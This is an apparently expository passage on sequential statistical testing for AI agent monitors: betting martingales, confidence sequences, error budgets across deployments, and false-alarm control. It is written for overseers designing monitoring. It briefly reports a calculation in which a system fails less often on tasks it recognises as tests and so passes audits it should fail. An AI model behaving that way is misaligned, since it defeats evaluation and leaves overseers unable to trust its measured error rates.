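$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t \ge 1) \le \alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20 if the hypothesis is true. Stopping when ahead or staking more after a loss can't raise that limit.

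The proof freezes the wealth at the moment it first reaches $1/\alpha$. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on the analysis of neural recordings, sketches it informally, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives it in full. Let $Z_t$ be the frozen wealth. Freezing amounts to not betting any more, so the expected value of $Z_T$ is still at most 1 for any $T$. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$ by time $T$, then $Z_T$ is at least $1/\alpha$, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

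$$1 \ge E[Z_T] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t \le T).$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the bound for every finite $T$, and letting $T$ grow gives it for all time. The argument doesn't involve a schedule of looks, so the error bound holds even if something in the data prompted the look, as *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) emphasises.

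The bound is slightly loose because wealth moves in jumps. A bettor who passes $20 usually lands somewhat above it, so the chance of passing it is a little below 1 in 20. Ramdas and colleagues identify this overshoot as the main source of the looseness.

### An alarm on audited verdicts

Suppose the company audits randomly chosen verdicts and tests the hypothesis that each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Let $X$ be 1 if the audited verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let the bettor's wealth change at each audit by the factor

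$$1 + 4\,(X - 0.05).$$

An error multiplies wealth by 4.8 and a correct verdict by 0.8. If the true chance of error is $p$, the average factor is $1 + 4(p - 0.05)$, which is at most 1 when $p \le 0.05$. The wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm at $20 is at most 5%.

Seven errors in 40 audits give a wealth of $4.8^7 \times 0.8^{33} \approx 37$, which is above the alarm level. Six errors give about 6, below it, because swapping one correct verdict for an error multiplies the wealth by six. The wealth after a given number of audits depends only on how many errors they contain, but early errors can set off the alarm before later correct verdicts reduce the wealth.

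| Number of errors | Latest audit at which this number sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 26 |
| 6 | 34 |
| 7 | 42 |

An ordinary test planned for exactly 40 audits would raise the alarm at five errors, because a monitor with a 5% error rate has a 4.8% chance of making five or more. The betting test needs seven errors by the 40th audit, but it could have raised the alarm much earlier, and it can continue for as long as the deployment does.

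### E-processes for broader hypotheses

The alarm works because a single ticket is fair, or worse than fair, for every error rate up to 5%. Some hypotheses are too broad for such a ticket to be useful. Suppose the company wants to test whether the monitor's error rate has stayed constant, whatever its value. A ticket that is fair for every possible rate can't pay more than $1 on an error, because the rate might be 100%, or more than $1 on a correct verdict, because the rate might be 0%, so a bettor can never gain from it.

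The solution is for the bettor to play a separate game for each possible constant rate, with tickets that are fair at that rate, and report the smallest fortune. If one of these rates is the true one, the fortune in its game is a test martingale, and the smallest fortune never exceeds it. The smallest fortune is therefore an e-process. A nonnegative process is an e-process if, for every distribution the hypothesis allows, it never exceeds some test martingale for that distribution. Because of this bound, Ville's inequality holds for e-processes too.

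For example, suppose the company plans a software update after 100 audits and fears that it will raise the error rate from 2% to 20%. The bettor's fortune in each game is the probability of the observed verdicts if the rate rises as feared, divided by their probability under that game's constant rate. If staff find 2 errors in the first 100 audits and 10 in the next 50, the constant rate that best fits the results is 12 in 150, or 8%. The fortune in that game is about $1,090, and it is larger in every other game, so the company can reject every constant rate at once. If the rate were constant, the probability of rejecting them all would be less than 1 in 1,000, provided that the company fixed the update's date and the two rates before the audits.

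Monitors of a single agent run can use the same idea. Sadhuka and colleagues' test, which uses ratios of score densities, is also an e-process.

### Certifying that the error rate is low

A silent alarm doesn't prove the error rate is acceptable. To show the rate is below 5%, the company reverses the bet and tests the hypothesis that each verdict has at least a 5% chance of being wrong. The factor becomes $1 + \lambda\,(0.05 - X)$, so the bettor gains from correct verdicts, and the company certifies the monitor when the fortune reaches $20.

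The largest possible bet, $\lambda = 1/0.95$, stakes all wealth on a correct verdict. A correct verdict then multiplies wealth by about 1.053, and an error reduces it to zero. Without errors, wealth reaches $20 after 59 audits. An ordinary test also needs 59 audits without errors, because $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$ is the first power of 0.95 below 5%.

The match follows from a general construction in *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), which turns any test with a fixed number of observations into an anytime test that gives the same result at the end. After each observation, one calculates the probability that the planned test will eventually reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true. For the 59-audit test, this probability is $0.95^{59-n}$ after $n$ error-free audits. It grows by a factor of $1/0.95$ with each error-free audit, as the boldest bettor's wealth does, and drops to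 zero after an error.

The same construction turns the ordinary 40-audit test into one that raises the alarm as soon as the fifth error occurs. But if there have been only four errors by audit 40, the bettor has nothing left to stake on audit 41. A company therefore gets the anytime guarantee without a drawback of this kind only if it stops at audit 40.

Ramdas and colleagues call staking everything "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because a bettor with nothing left can't gain from later evidence, however strong. A slightly milder bet, with $\lambda = 1$, multiplies wealth by 1.05 for a correct verdict and by 0.05 for an error. It needs 62 error-free audits instead of 59, but it leaves some wealth after an error. A still milder bet, with $\lambda = 0.8$, has factors of 1.04 and 0.24. The table gives the number of audits needed for a certificate. For the second column, the company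 must fix both the number of audits and the number of errors it will allow before it starts.

| Errors found | Ordinary test | Boldest bet | Factors 1.05 and 0.05 | Factors 1.04 and 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 62 | 77 |
| 1 | 93 | never | 124 | 114 |
| 2 | 124 | never | 187 | 152 |

The certificate's usefulness depends on what counts as an error. If 1% of runs are harmful, the mildest bet in the table would take about 120 audits on average to certify a monitor that never raises an alarm. A company worried about misses should audit harmful runs separately, or at least define $X$ as harm among the runs that raised no alarm and set a much lower limit.

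### Choosing how much to stake

A valid test can have no power to detect a bad monitor. For example, a bettor who never stakes anything keeps $1 forever, so a test based on that bettor's wealth raises no false alarms but also never detects anything.

A large stake can also fail. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, twice the limit. The alarm bet with factors of 4.8 and 0.8 then multiplies wealth by 1.20 on average at each audit. But the most likely result of ten audits is one error, which multiplies wealth by $4.8 \times 0.8^9 \approx 0.64$. The average is high only because of rare sequences with many errors. A variation on Ville's argument, applied to the wealth raised to the power 0.268, shows that this bet has at most a 45% chance of ever raising the alarm, even if the audits continue forever.

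Repeated bets should be compared by the expected logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth, because the logarithms of successive factors add up. For a suspected error rate $q$, the bet with the fastest expected growth multiplies wealth by $q/0.05$ after an error and by $(1-q)/0.95$ after a correct verdict. Each factor is the outcome's probability at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the 5% limit. The best factors are 4.8 and 0.8 for a suspected rate of 24%, and 2 and about 0.95 for a suspected rate of 10%.

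Dividing $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ by the expected growth per audit gives a lower bound on the average number of audits before the alarm. The bound is close to the true average if the overshoot is small.

| True error rate | Bet tuned to 24% | Bet tuned to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | wealth tends to shrink | 145 |
| 15% | 66 | 52 |
| 20% | 22 | 31 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 |

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains why users are sometimes disappointed when they replace ordinary tests with e-values. Power (the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis at a set sample size) and expected log growth are different goals. Maximising power produces an all-or-nothing ticket, and its expected log growth is minus infinity because it sometimes pays zero. Ramdas and Wang prefer log growth when more data may come, but they think ordinary tests may be better in rigid settings. For the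 office monitor, the choice depends on whether the company can commit to a fixed number of audits in advance.

A company that doesn't know which error rate to expect can split the initial dollar, for example by putting 50 cents on the bet tuned to 24% and 50 cents on the bet tuned to 10%, and let each half grow separately. The total is still a test supermartingale, and it is always at least half of what the better bet would have produced with the full dollar. At a true error rate of 10%, splitting the dollar adds at most about 34 audits to the 145 in the table. The company can split the dollar among more bets, but this can add more audits.

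### From regret to a confidence sequence

Splitting the dollar among all possible fixed bets gives a bettor who competes with whichever one turns out best. This is an online learning problem. The regret $R_t$ is the logarithm of the best fixed bet's wealth minus the logarithm of the bettor's own wealth:

$$R_t = \ln M_t^* - \ln M_t .$$

The information theorist Thomas Cover devised this strategy in 1991 for dividing money between stocks and called it the universal portfolio. In a later version by Cover and Erik Ordentlich, the regret after $t$ rounds, each a bet on one yes-or-no outcome, is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\pi t)$ for any sequence of outcomes. After 40 audits this bound is 2.42, so the bettor has at least about $e^{-2.42}$, or one eleventh, of the best fixed bet's wealth. The regret grows much more slowly than the $\sqrt{T}$ regret of the earlier learners because the loss here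 is logarithmic.

Orabona and Jun (2022), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, turned this bound into a confidence sequence for the error rate. The method works as follows:

1. For every candidate error rate $m$ between 0 and 1, imagine a bettor playing against the hypothesis that the true rate is exactly $m$.
2. After each audit, calculate the wealth that the best fixed bet would have earned in each game.
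3. Divide it by $e^{R_t}$, using the upper bound on the regret. The bettor has at least this much.
4. Permanently discard every $m$ for which the result has reached $1/\alpha$, and keep the rest as the interval.

The wealth of the bettor playing against the true rate has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$, so the method has at most that probability of ever discarding the true rate. The best fixed bet and the regret bound are enough to apply the method, so nobody has to run the bettors or work out their stakes. The method can discard wrong candidates because, as Ryu and Bhatt prove, for any wrong $m$ some bet against it makes money on average. A betting strategy with lower regret discards wrong candidates sooner, which gives narrower intervals.

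For right-or-wrong verdicts, step 2 has a closed formula. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of errors, the rule keeps $m$ as long as

$$t\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{m} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-m}\right] < \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + R_t .$$

With 7 errors in 40 audits, the right-hand side is $3.00 + 2.42 = 5.42$, and the interval runs from 3.9% to 41.8%. An ordinary exact 95% interval, valid for a single planned look, runs from 7.3% to 32.8%.

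The confidence sequence therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of 5%, although the alarm bet has reached $37 on the same data. The alarm bet was designed for one suspicion and happened to suit the data, whereas the universal bettor spreads the dollar over every possible stake in both directions. A company should use a targeted bet if it has one specific question, and the confidence sequence if it wants an estimate it can consult at any time. With 500 errors in 10,000 audits, the sequence gives an interval from 4.2% to 5.9%, compared with about 4.6% to 5.4% for an ordinary interval.

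Orabona and Jun also refine the regret bound for the observed data, which narrows the intervals further. Their intervals exclude some values even after one audit, but at 95% confidence they can still be 97.5 percentage points wide at that point.

### How fast the intervals can shrink

The width of the interval after $n$ audits is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + R_n}{n}} .$$

If regret grows like $\ln n$, the interval shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. When the hypothesis is true, the best possible order for regret is $\ln\ln n$. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far a running average strays from its true value over an infinite sequence. Orabona and Jun reached that order with a second strategy that puts most of the dollar on very small stakes, where the best fixed bet tends to lie when the hypothesis is true. But they restricted the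 range of stakes, so for some sequences the regret against the full range grows in proportion to $n$.

Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) removed this conflict in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*. Their strategy also favours small stakes but keeps some money on every permitted one. Its regret is at most of order $\ln n$ on every sequence of outcomes. On sequences where the bettor's wealth stays bounded, the regret eventually falls to about $\ln\ln n$ (more exactly, $\ln\ln V_n$, where $V_n$ is the sum of the squared deviations from the hypothesised rate). If the hypothesis is true and $V_n$ grows without limit, the wealth stays bounded with probability 1. A candidate stays in the interval only while the wealth from betting against it is bounded, so the smaller regret determines the interval's width in the long run.

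Regret has a modest effect on the width of a monitor's interval. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 audits, $\ln n$ rises from 9.2 to 13.8 and $\ln\ln n$ from 2.2 to 2.6. But the width depends on the square root of the sum of the regret and $\ln(1/\alpha)$. At 10,000 audits and 95% confidence, even a bettor with no regret would have an interval only about 39% narrower than the universal portfolio's.

The constants in the new bound are also large when errors are rare. One of them is 2 divided by the square of the hypothesised rate, which is 800 for a rate of 5%. Agrawal and Ramdas note that they didn't optimise several of these constants. At any realistic horizon, the numerical guarantee for a 5% error rate therefore comes from the logarithmic bound, which is about $\ln(1+n) + 2.8$ for their strategy. The $\ln\ln n$ regret bound has a finite version, but in practice it is useful for such a monitor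 only asymptotically.

The wider range of stakes may help more. In the alarm example, the earlier restricted strategy can't use a $\lambda$ above 1, although values up to 20 are permitted. If the true error rate is 24%, the best restricted bet increases log wealth by 0.12 per audit and the best unrestricted bet by 0.21. Ignoring regret, the alarm would then take roughly 25 audits with the restricted bet and 14 with the unrestricted one. A test for rare errors needs large stakes, so the new strategy's protection against slow growth matters well before its $\ln\ln n$ rate does.

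Some of the extra width comes from not fixing the horizon. Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, analyses regret and concentration bounds as parts of one repeated game and finds two advantages to knowing the horizon. The user can set the scale of the bets in advance, and doesn't have to reserve anything for looks that nobody will take. A company that will read the interval only once, after a planned number of audits, gains nothing by giving up these advantages.

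### What the hypothesis must hold for

Betting tests don't require independent outcomes, but the hypothesis has to hold at each audit given everything seen before it. A limit on the long-run average isn't enough. If the monitor is wrong on the first five audited verdicts and right on the next 95, its error rate over the 100 audits is exactly 5%, yet the alarm sounds at the second error. The alarm is evidence that the chance of error exceeded 5% at some point, but it isn't evidence about the average over all 100 audits.

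Overlooking this distinction is more dangerous with certificates. Reaching $20 in the reversed test is evidence against the hypothesis that the chance of error was at least 5% at every audit so far. If the monitor makes no errors before a software update and errs on half of its verdicts afterwards, a certificate from before the update is correct but no longer useful. To apply it to later runs, the company must assume that the error rate hasn't changed.

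### Placing bets before the outcomes

The bettor may use all earlier results to choose the next stake, but must choose it before seeing the next label. A bettor who saw the label first would stake heavily on errors and nothing on correct verdicts, and would reach $20 against any monitor that makes at least two errors.

Running several bettors and reporting only the richest also breaks the guarantee, though less obviously. If each of 16 bettors has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises one could be as high as 80%. Averaging the bettors' wealth is valid even if they all use the same data, as long as the company sets the weights beforehand. Multiplying their wealth is valid if each bettor's tickets are fair given what the previous bettors saw, so a second team can take over the first team's wealth and continue the test.

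### Choosing which verdicts to audit

The choice of which verdicts to audit can depend on the past, but it affects which runs the measured errors represent. If staff audit only suspicious runs, the test's result applies only to those runs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines a language model's judgements of every item with human labels for some of them. Its auditing rule can favour some items, but every item must have at least a fixed minimum chance of being audited, and the expected share of audited items must stay within a budget in the long run.

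A standard correction for unequal audit chances is to divide each error found by the probability that its run was audited. If staff audit suspicious runs with probability 50% and other runs with probability 5%, an error counts as 2 in the first group and 20 in the second, and an unaudited run counts as 0. On average, these values match the error rate across all runs, but the certifying bettor can now lose much more on a single error, so the stake has to be smaller. With these probabilities, the boldest certifying bet needs 1,197 runs without a discovered error. If a tenth of runs are suspicious, staff audit about 114 of the 1,197, compared with 59 audits when every run has the same chance of being audited.

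### Estimated limits and imperfect labels

The 5% limit in the office example is fixed, but often the hypothesis contains an estimate, such as the monitor's error rate last year, and the effect of a small mistake in that estimate can accumulate over many audits. Suppose the company estimated last year's error rate at 5% and tests whether the rate is still at most that, but the true rate was 6% and hasn't changed. A bettor tuned to 6% would reach $20 after about 3,000 audits on average, triggering an alarm for a change that never happened.

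*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers teams that release changes to language-model products on the basis of offline evaluations. The teams audit a share of the releases and compare the results with a predicted average, and a betting test signals when the prediction no longer holds. In simulations, the test gave false alarms in 2.5% of cases, within the 5% limit. However, the paper warns that estimating the parameters on separate data doesn't make the test valid, and that a fully valid version would have to account for uncertainty in the estimates.

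Audit labels can be wrong too. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that sends experts first to the labels that matter most for a final score. In its experiments, the method typically reached the desired precision with fewer audits than other anytime methods. Its guarantees depend on the experts' labels being correct, although the paper acknowledges that experts also make mistakes. If the office monitor is wrong on 4% of verdicts, and staff recognise every error but also mark 2% of the correct verdicts as wrong, the audits show an error rate of 5.9%. A well-chosen bet would then eventually reach $20 even though the monitor is within its limit, and more audits would make this false alarm more likely.

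## Dividing an error budget over a deployment

A betting test can keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% for one hypothesis, but a deployed monitor gives a verdict on every run. Over a long deployment, even a low error rate produces many errors. The company therefore has to set an error budget, the total error it will accept over the horizon, and divide it among runs, checks and versions of the system.

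### A million runs in a quarter

Suppose the office agent completes a million runs in a quarter and one run in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. These are the expected numbers of runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful runs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 fine runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Staff receive a false alarm about every 13 minutes, day and night. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and the monitor still misses ten harmful runs.

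Now suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of missing any harmful run that quarter. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the monitor misses each harmful run with probability $m$, then

$$P(\text{any miss}) \le 100\,m,$$

so a miss rate of 0.05% is low enough. The bound doesn't require independent misses, which is important because a monitor that fails to recognise one kind of leak will probably miss it every time. It also costs very little here, since independent misses would allow a rate of 0.0513%. But it does depend on the number of harmful runs. If there are 300 instead of 100, the same miss rate guarantees only 15%.

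Confirming such a low rate takes far more data than the deployment supplies. If a monitor catches all of $n$ independent harmful runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, a standard formula that *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) applies to the failure rates of AI deployments. The limit falls to 0.05% at about 6,000 runs, or about 9,500 if the monitor misses one. A monitor that only just meets the target will usually fail this test, because a 90% chance of catching all 6,000 requires a true miss rate of about 0.002%.

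At 100 harmful runs a quarter, collecting 6,000 would take 15 years, even if staff found every one. By then the company would have replaced both the agent and the monitor. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful runs in one quarter, this would only show that its miss rate is below about 3%, which still allows three misses a quarter. When harms are this rare, ordinary use can reveal a bad monitor but doesn't produce enough data to confirm that a monitor is very good.

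The company could stage harmful runs instead, but the result would then apply only to staged harm. An agent might also recognise the tests. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails on 6% of real tasks, above a limit of 5%, but fails 60% less often on any task it recognises as a test. It has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 400 tasks if it recognises every test, and a 0.2% chance if it recognises none.

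A second monitor could reduce the amount of testing needed. If two monitors each miss 2.2% of harmful runs and their misses are independent, only 0.05% of harmful runs get past both. About 130 harmful runs without a miss would confirm the 2.2% rate for one monitor. But testing each monitor separately cannot show that their misses are independent, and two language models may well overlook the same things.

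The union bound also allows unequal shares. If 40 of the 100 harmful runs involve email, the company could assign 4 percentage points of the 5% total risk to those runs and 1 point to the other 60, which gives miss rates of 0.1% and 0.017% per run. The company has to specify these shares because a limit on the overall rate doesn't limit the rate in any one group. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this point about false alarms in monitors for language-model agents. For example, the overall false-alarm rate can be 1% even if the rate is 20% in a legal department that accounts for 5% of the runs.

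Checking a small group separately requires auditing many more tasks. deVadoss considers a group that makes up 1% of a system's tasks and has a failure rate of 15%, while the rest have a rate of 2%. A random audit of 400 tasks would certify the system's overall failure rate as below 5% in 85% of cases. A separate guarantee for the group would take about 31,200 randomly chosen tasks, because only one in a hundred belongs to it.

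### Spreading a budget over time

The company also wants to know whether the monitor's error rate has risen. It could run one test for the whole deployment, since Ville's inequality covers all looks at the data together, but a long good record can hide a recent problem. GLIDE's documentation warns about this for alarms based on the average error rate since launch. Suppose the rate is 2% for a year and then jumps to 10%. With the same number of audits each week, the average doesn't pass 5% until the 32nd week after the jump. A betting test can be slow for a similar reason, because a bettor who has lost money all year has to win it back before the test can raise an alarm.

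Running a fresh test each week avoids the delay, but each test uses part of the error budget. If the company plans exactly 52 tests and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, it can allow each test a false-alarm probability of $5\%/52$, or about 0.1%. By the union bound, the overall chance is at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent.

If nobody knows when the deployment will end, equal shares don't work, because any fixed share eventually exhausts the budget. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within 5%. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the company can give check $k$

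$$\alpha_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}\times 5\%.$$

Another option is to halve the share each time, starting at 2.5%.

| Check | Equal shares | Shares falling as $1/k^2$ | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.096% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.096% | 0.030% | 0.0049% |
| 26 | 0.096% | 0.0045% | 0.00000007% |
| 52 | 0.096% | 0.0011% | effectively zero |

The $1/k^2$ schedule is more lenient than equal shares for the first five checks and stricter afterwards. The number of audits required grows much more slowly than the error allowance shrinks. For a one-sided test on a normally distributed average, with an 80% chance of detecting a given change, equal shares require about 2.5 times as many audits as an unadjusted 5% test, and the 52nd check on the $1/k^2$ schedule requires about 4.2 times as many. A company that can increase its audits can therefore use the $1/k^2$ schedule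 without knowing the horizon, but if it has a fixed number of audits a week, its checks will gradually lose their power to detect changes.

### Thresholds that change over a known horizon

A single test can also distribute its false-alarm risk unevenly over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots and other systems with random disturbances. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of the system. If this number is at least 1 outside a safe region and never rises on average, its starting value is an upper limit on the chance that the system ever leaves the region. A function learned from data may lack these properties in use, so the monitor bets that the number does rise on average.

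Let $M_t$ be the bettor's wealth after step $t$, and let $K$ be the planned number of steps. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$M_t \ge \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}.$$

With $a = 1$, this is the usual fixed threshold of $1/\alpha$. With $a > 1$, the threshold starts higher and falls to $1/\alpha$ at the last step. For $a \ge 1$ and a valid certificate, Cao and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{alarm by step } t) \le \alpha\, a^{-(K-t)}.$$

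The threshold up to step $t$ is never below $a^{K-t}/\alpha$, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm by that step is at most $\alpha/a^{K-t}$. In the default setting, $\alpha$ is 5%, $K$ is 400 and $a$ is about 1.01. The threshold falls from about \$1,080 to \$20, and the false-alarm chance is at most 0.7% by step 200 and 5% by step 400.

If $a$ is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises. This catches early problems sooner but increases the false-alarm bound to $\alpha\,a^{-(K-1)}$. With $a$ at about 0.9975, the threshold starts at about $7 and the bound is 13.6%.

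Knowing the horizon doesn't make this test more sensitive at the same error level, because the falling threshold is never below the fixed one and so can't trigger an earlier alarm on the same bets. Cao and colleagues show that any preset threshold that drops below $1/\alpha$ at some step breaks the 5% limit for some possible sequence of wealth. To gain sensitivity from a known horizon, the company has to change the bets.

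The choice of threshold can still matter a lot. Cao and colleagues tested a robot arm in 180 runs with injected faults, setting $\alpha$ to 10%. Without a monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 46% of runs. With a monitor whose alarm stopped the arm, this fell to 36% for a falling threshold, 22% for a fixed one and 11% for a rising one. The rising threshold's false-alarm bound was 27%, however. Some faults pushed the arm out within 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

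These limits apply to one run. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing $\alpha$ by the number of runs if the company needs a limit for all runs combined. For a million office runs, this would raise each run's threshold from $20 to $20 million. The bettor's log wealth would have to grow about 5.6 times as much, and a twelve-step run may be too short for that.

### One lifetime budget for repeated revisions

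Companies also change the rules that a monitor enforces. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies monitors whose specification, the formal rule they check, changes during use. In a hospital, a rule might require staff to respond to at least 90% of low-oxygen alarms within a set time. An AI system proposes a revised rule, and a separate program activates it only after testing it on new cases.

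All the revisions share one lifetime budget $\delta$. The first gets $\delta/2$, the next $\delta/4$, and so on. The program can check the evidence for a revision after every new case, because the revision's share is divided among these checks in proportion to $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number of cases so far. A revision is unsupported if the average chance of success in the cases used to test it was below the required level. Lanotte proves that the chance of ever activating an unsupported revision is at most $\delta$, however the AI system chooses its proposals.

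The proof requires the program to fix the proposal and its share of the budget before it sees the test cases. The proof also allows only one proposal for each active rule, so a proposal that never passes blocks all later ones. The guarantee covers cases after activation only if conditions stay the same.

Lanotte compared tests that divide the error budget with an ordinary test repeated after each case, using a required success rate of 90%. When the true rate was 89.9%, the repeated test wrongly activated the revision in 190 of 1,000 simulations, while the tests with a divided budget never did. However, dividing the budget made good revisions slower to pass. At a true success rate of 98%, the repeated test needed a median of 54 cases, an exact test with a divided budget needed 240, and Lanotte's more general test, which doesn't assume independent cases, needed 1,461.

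A revision can also do well overall and badly on the cases that matter most. In a simulated hospital, one proposed rule had a success rate of 95% overall but only 61% for critical alarms. The rule passed a test of the overall rate but failed under Lanotte's method, which splits each revision's share of the error budget between the overall rate and the critical cases. In another example, the check on critical cases requires 928 of them without a failure. If critical cases make up 1% of all cases, the program has to observe about 92,800 cases to collect that many.

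Halving the error budget for each new test becomes a serious problem if the amount of evidence stays fixed. deVadoss simulated a deployment that a company withdraws and resubmits for approval 24 times, with an audit of 400 runs each time. Acceptable versions had a failure rate of 2%, and unacceptable ones were exactly at the 5% limit. The halving budget led to at least one false approval in 1% of the simulations, but it approved only 21% of the acceptable versions. A fresh 5% error budget for each audit approved 94% of the acceptable versions, with at least one false approval in 23% of the simulations.

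*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes the same problem for agents that propose changes to themselves and recommends reporting the chance of accepting a good update alongside the error guarantee. Without that figure, a program that rejects every update would look perfect.

### Restarting after an alarm

After a genuine alarm, the company repairs the agent and starts monitoring again. If every new test has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches 100% as tests accumulate, just as it does with repeated weekly tests. Giving each new test a smaller error budget can prevent this, but it makes later problems increasingly hard to detect.

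*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) distinguishes a detector used only once from one that restarts after every alarm. For a detector that restarts, it is often better to control the average time between false alarms, called the average run length. A "run" here is a stretch of monitoring, not a task. If $T$ is the time of the first alarm, the average run length is $E_\infty[T]$, the expected value of $T$ when nothing ever changes.

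If a weekly test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the first false alarm comes after 100 weeks on average. The chance of at least one in the first year is 41%, and one is certain eventually, as Song (2026) points out for tests of this kind in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*.

The average gives little information about when false alarms happen. A monitor whose first false alarm comes in week 1 half the time and in week 199 the other half also has an average of 100 weeks. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm at fixed times.

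One way to get both is to start a new bettor with $1 every week and add up the wealth of all the bettors. If nothing has changed, the expected total after $t$ weeks is at most $t$ dollars. This total is an example of an e-detector, a process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches $b$ dollars, then

$$E_\infty[T] \ge b \quad\text{and}\quad P_\infty(T \le t) \le \frac{t}{b}.$$

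The inequality on the right has the same proof as Ville's inequality, except that the expected total is at most $t$ instead of 1. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves a converse. Suppose that, for any stopping time, a rule's chance of raising a false alarm by then is at most the expected stopping time divided by $b$. Then some e-detector with threshold $b$ produces exactly the same alarms.

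With $b = 1{,}040$, the office monitor has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year and an average of at least 20 years between false alarms. If a 5% budget is instead divided equally among the first year's bettors, a single bettor must reach $1,040 alone. The bettors' total wealth reaches that level no later than any one bettor's does, so using the total gives the same one-year guarantee with alarms that are as early or earlier. The threshold for the total also stays at $1,040 throughout the deployment, whereas on the $1/k^2$ schedule a bettor who starts in week 260 would need about $2.2 million.

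The average time between false alarms works well when one monitor watches one system, restarts are easy and each false alarm takes about the same amount of staff time. The company can then convert the average directly into total staff time. If an alarm shuts down a service that customers can't do without, a limit on the chance of any false alarm over a stated horizon is better, because a monitor with a long average can still cause a shutdown in the first week.

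### The share of alarms that are false

Suppose the company monitors 500 agents separately, and each monitor averages 1,040 weeks between false alarms. The company as a whole will then get one about every two weeks. Staff with a list of agents to investigate will want to know how many entries on it are mistakes. The false discovery rate answers this question. If the list has $N$ entries and $V$ of them are false, it is

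$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(N,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the fraction zero when the list is empty.

For the million office runs, the false discovery rate is about 99%. Reducing it to 50% without missing more harmful runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 fine runs. The false discovery rate also depends on how common harmful runs are, and would be about 52% for the original monitor if one run in 100 were harmful.

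The false discovery rate is suitable when many alarms arrive together and staff act on each one separately. Lindon, of Netflix, gives an example in a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*. Before a software update reaches all users, a trial on a small group of devices may monitor hundreds of measurements at once. The e-BH method controls the false discovery rate in such trials, no matter how the measurements depend on each other.

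With 500 agents and a 5% limit, e-BH finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ agents with the most evidence each have a wealth of at least $500/(0.05\,k)$ dollars, and reports those agents. Reporting one agent requires a wealth of $10,000, but reporting ten requires only $1,000 each, whereas the union bound would require $10,000 for every agent.

A low false discovery rate is hard to guarantee when there may be no changes to detect. If no agent has changed, every report is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting anything. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this guarantee conflicts with the use of restarted monitors. If the average time between false alarms is finite, an alarm eventually comes even when nothing has changed. A company that waits for the first alarm and reports it will then have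 a false discovery rate of 100%, even if the average wait is 10,000 weeks. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, adds that strict control can cause long delays in detecting late changes because the alarm threshold keeps rising.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting "error over patience", which is the false discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% over an expected 52 weeks, the company sets this ratio to 0.096% per week. It can then stop and report using any stopping rule that averages at most 52 weeks. Longer monitoring allows more error, so the guarantee is weaker than a permanent 5% limit, but the alarm threshold doesn't have to keep rising.

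For approvals that come one after another, the company can use alpha-investing, in which each test uses some of the error budget and each approval adds some back. In deVadoss's simulation of 24 resubmissions, alpha-investing approved 92% of the acceptable versions, compared with 21% for halving. It limits a measure closely related to the false discovery rate, which was 2.7%. But 34% of the simulation runs included at least one false approval, so the method is a poor choice if a single bad version could do irreversible damage.

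## Experiments on monitors that stop a single run

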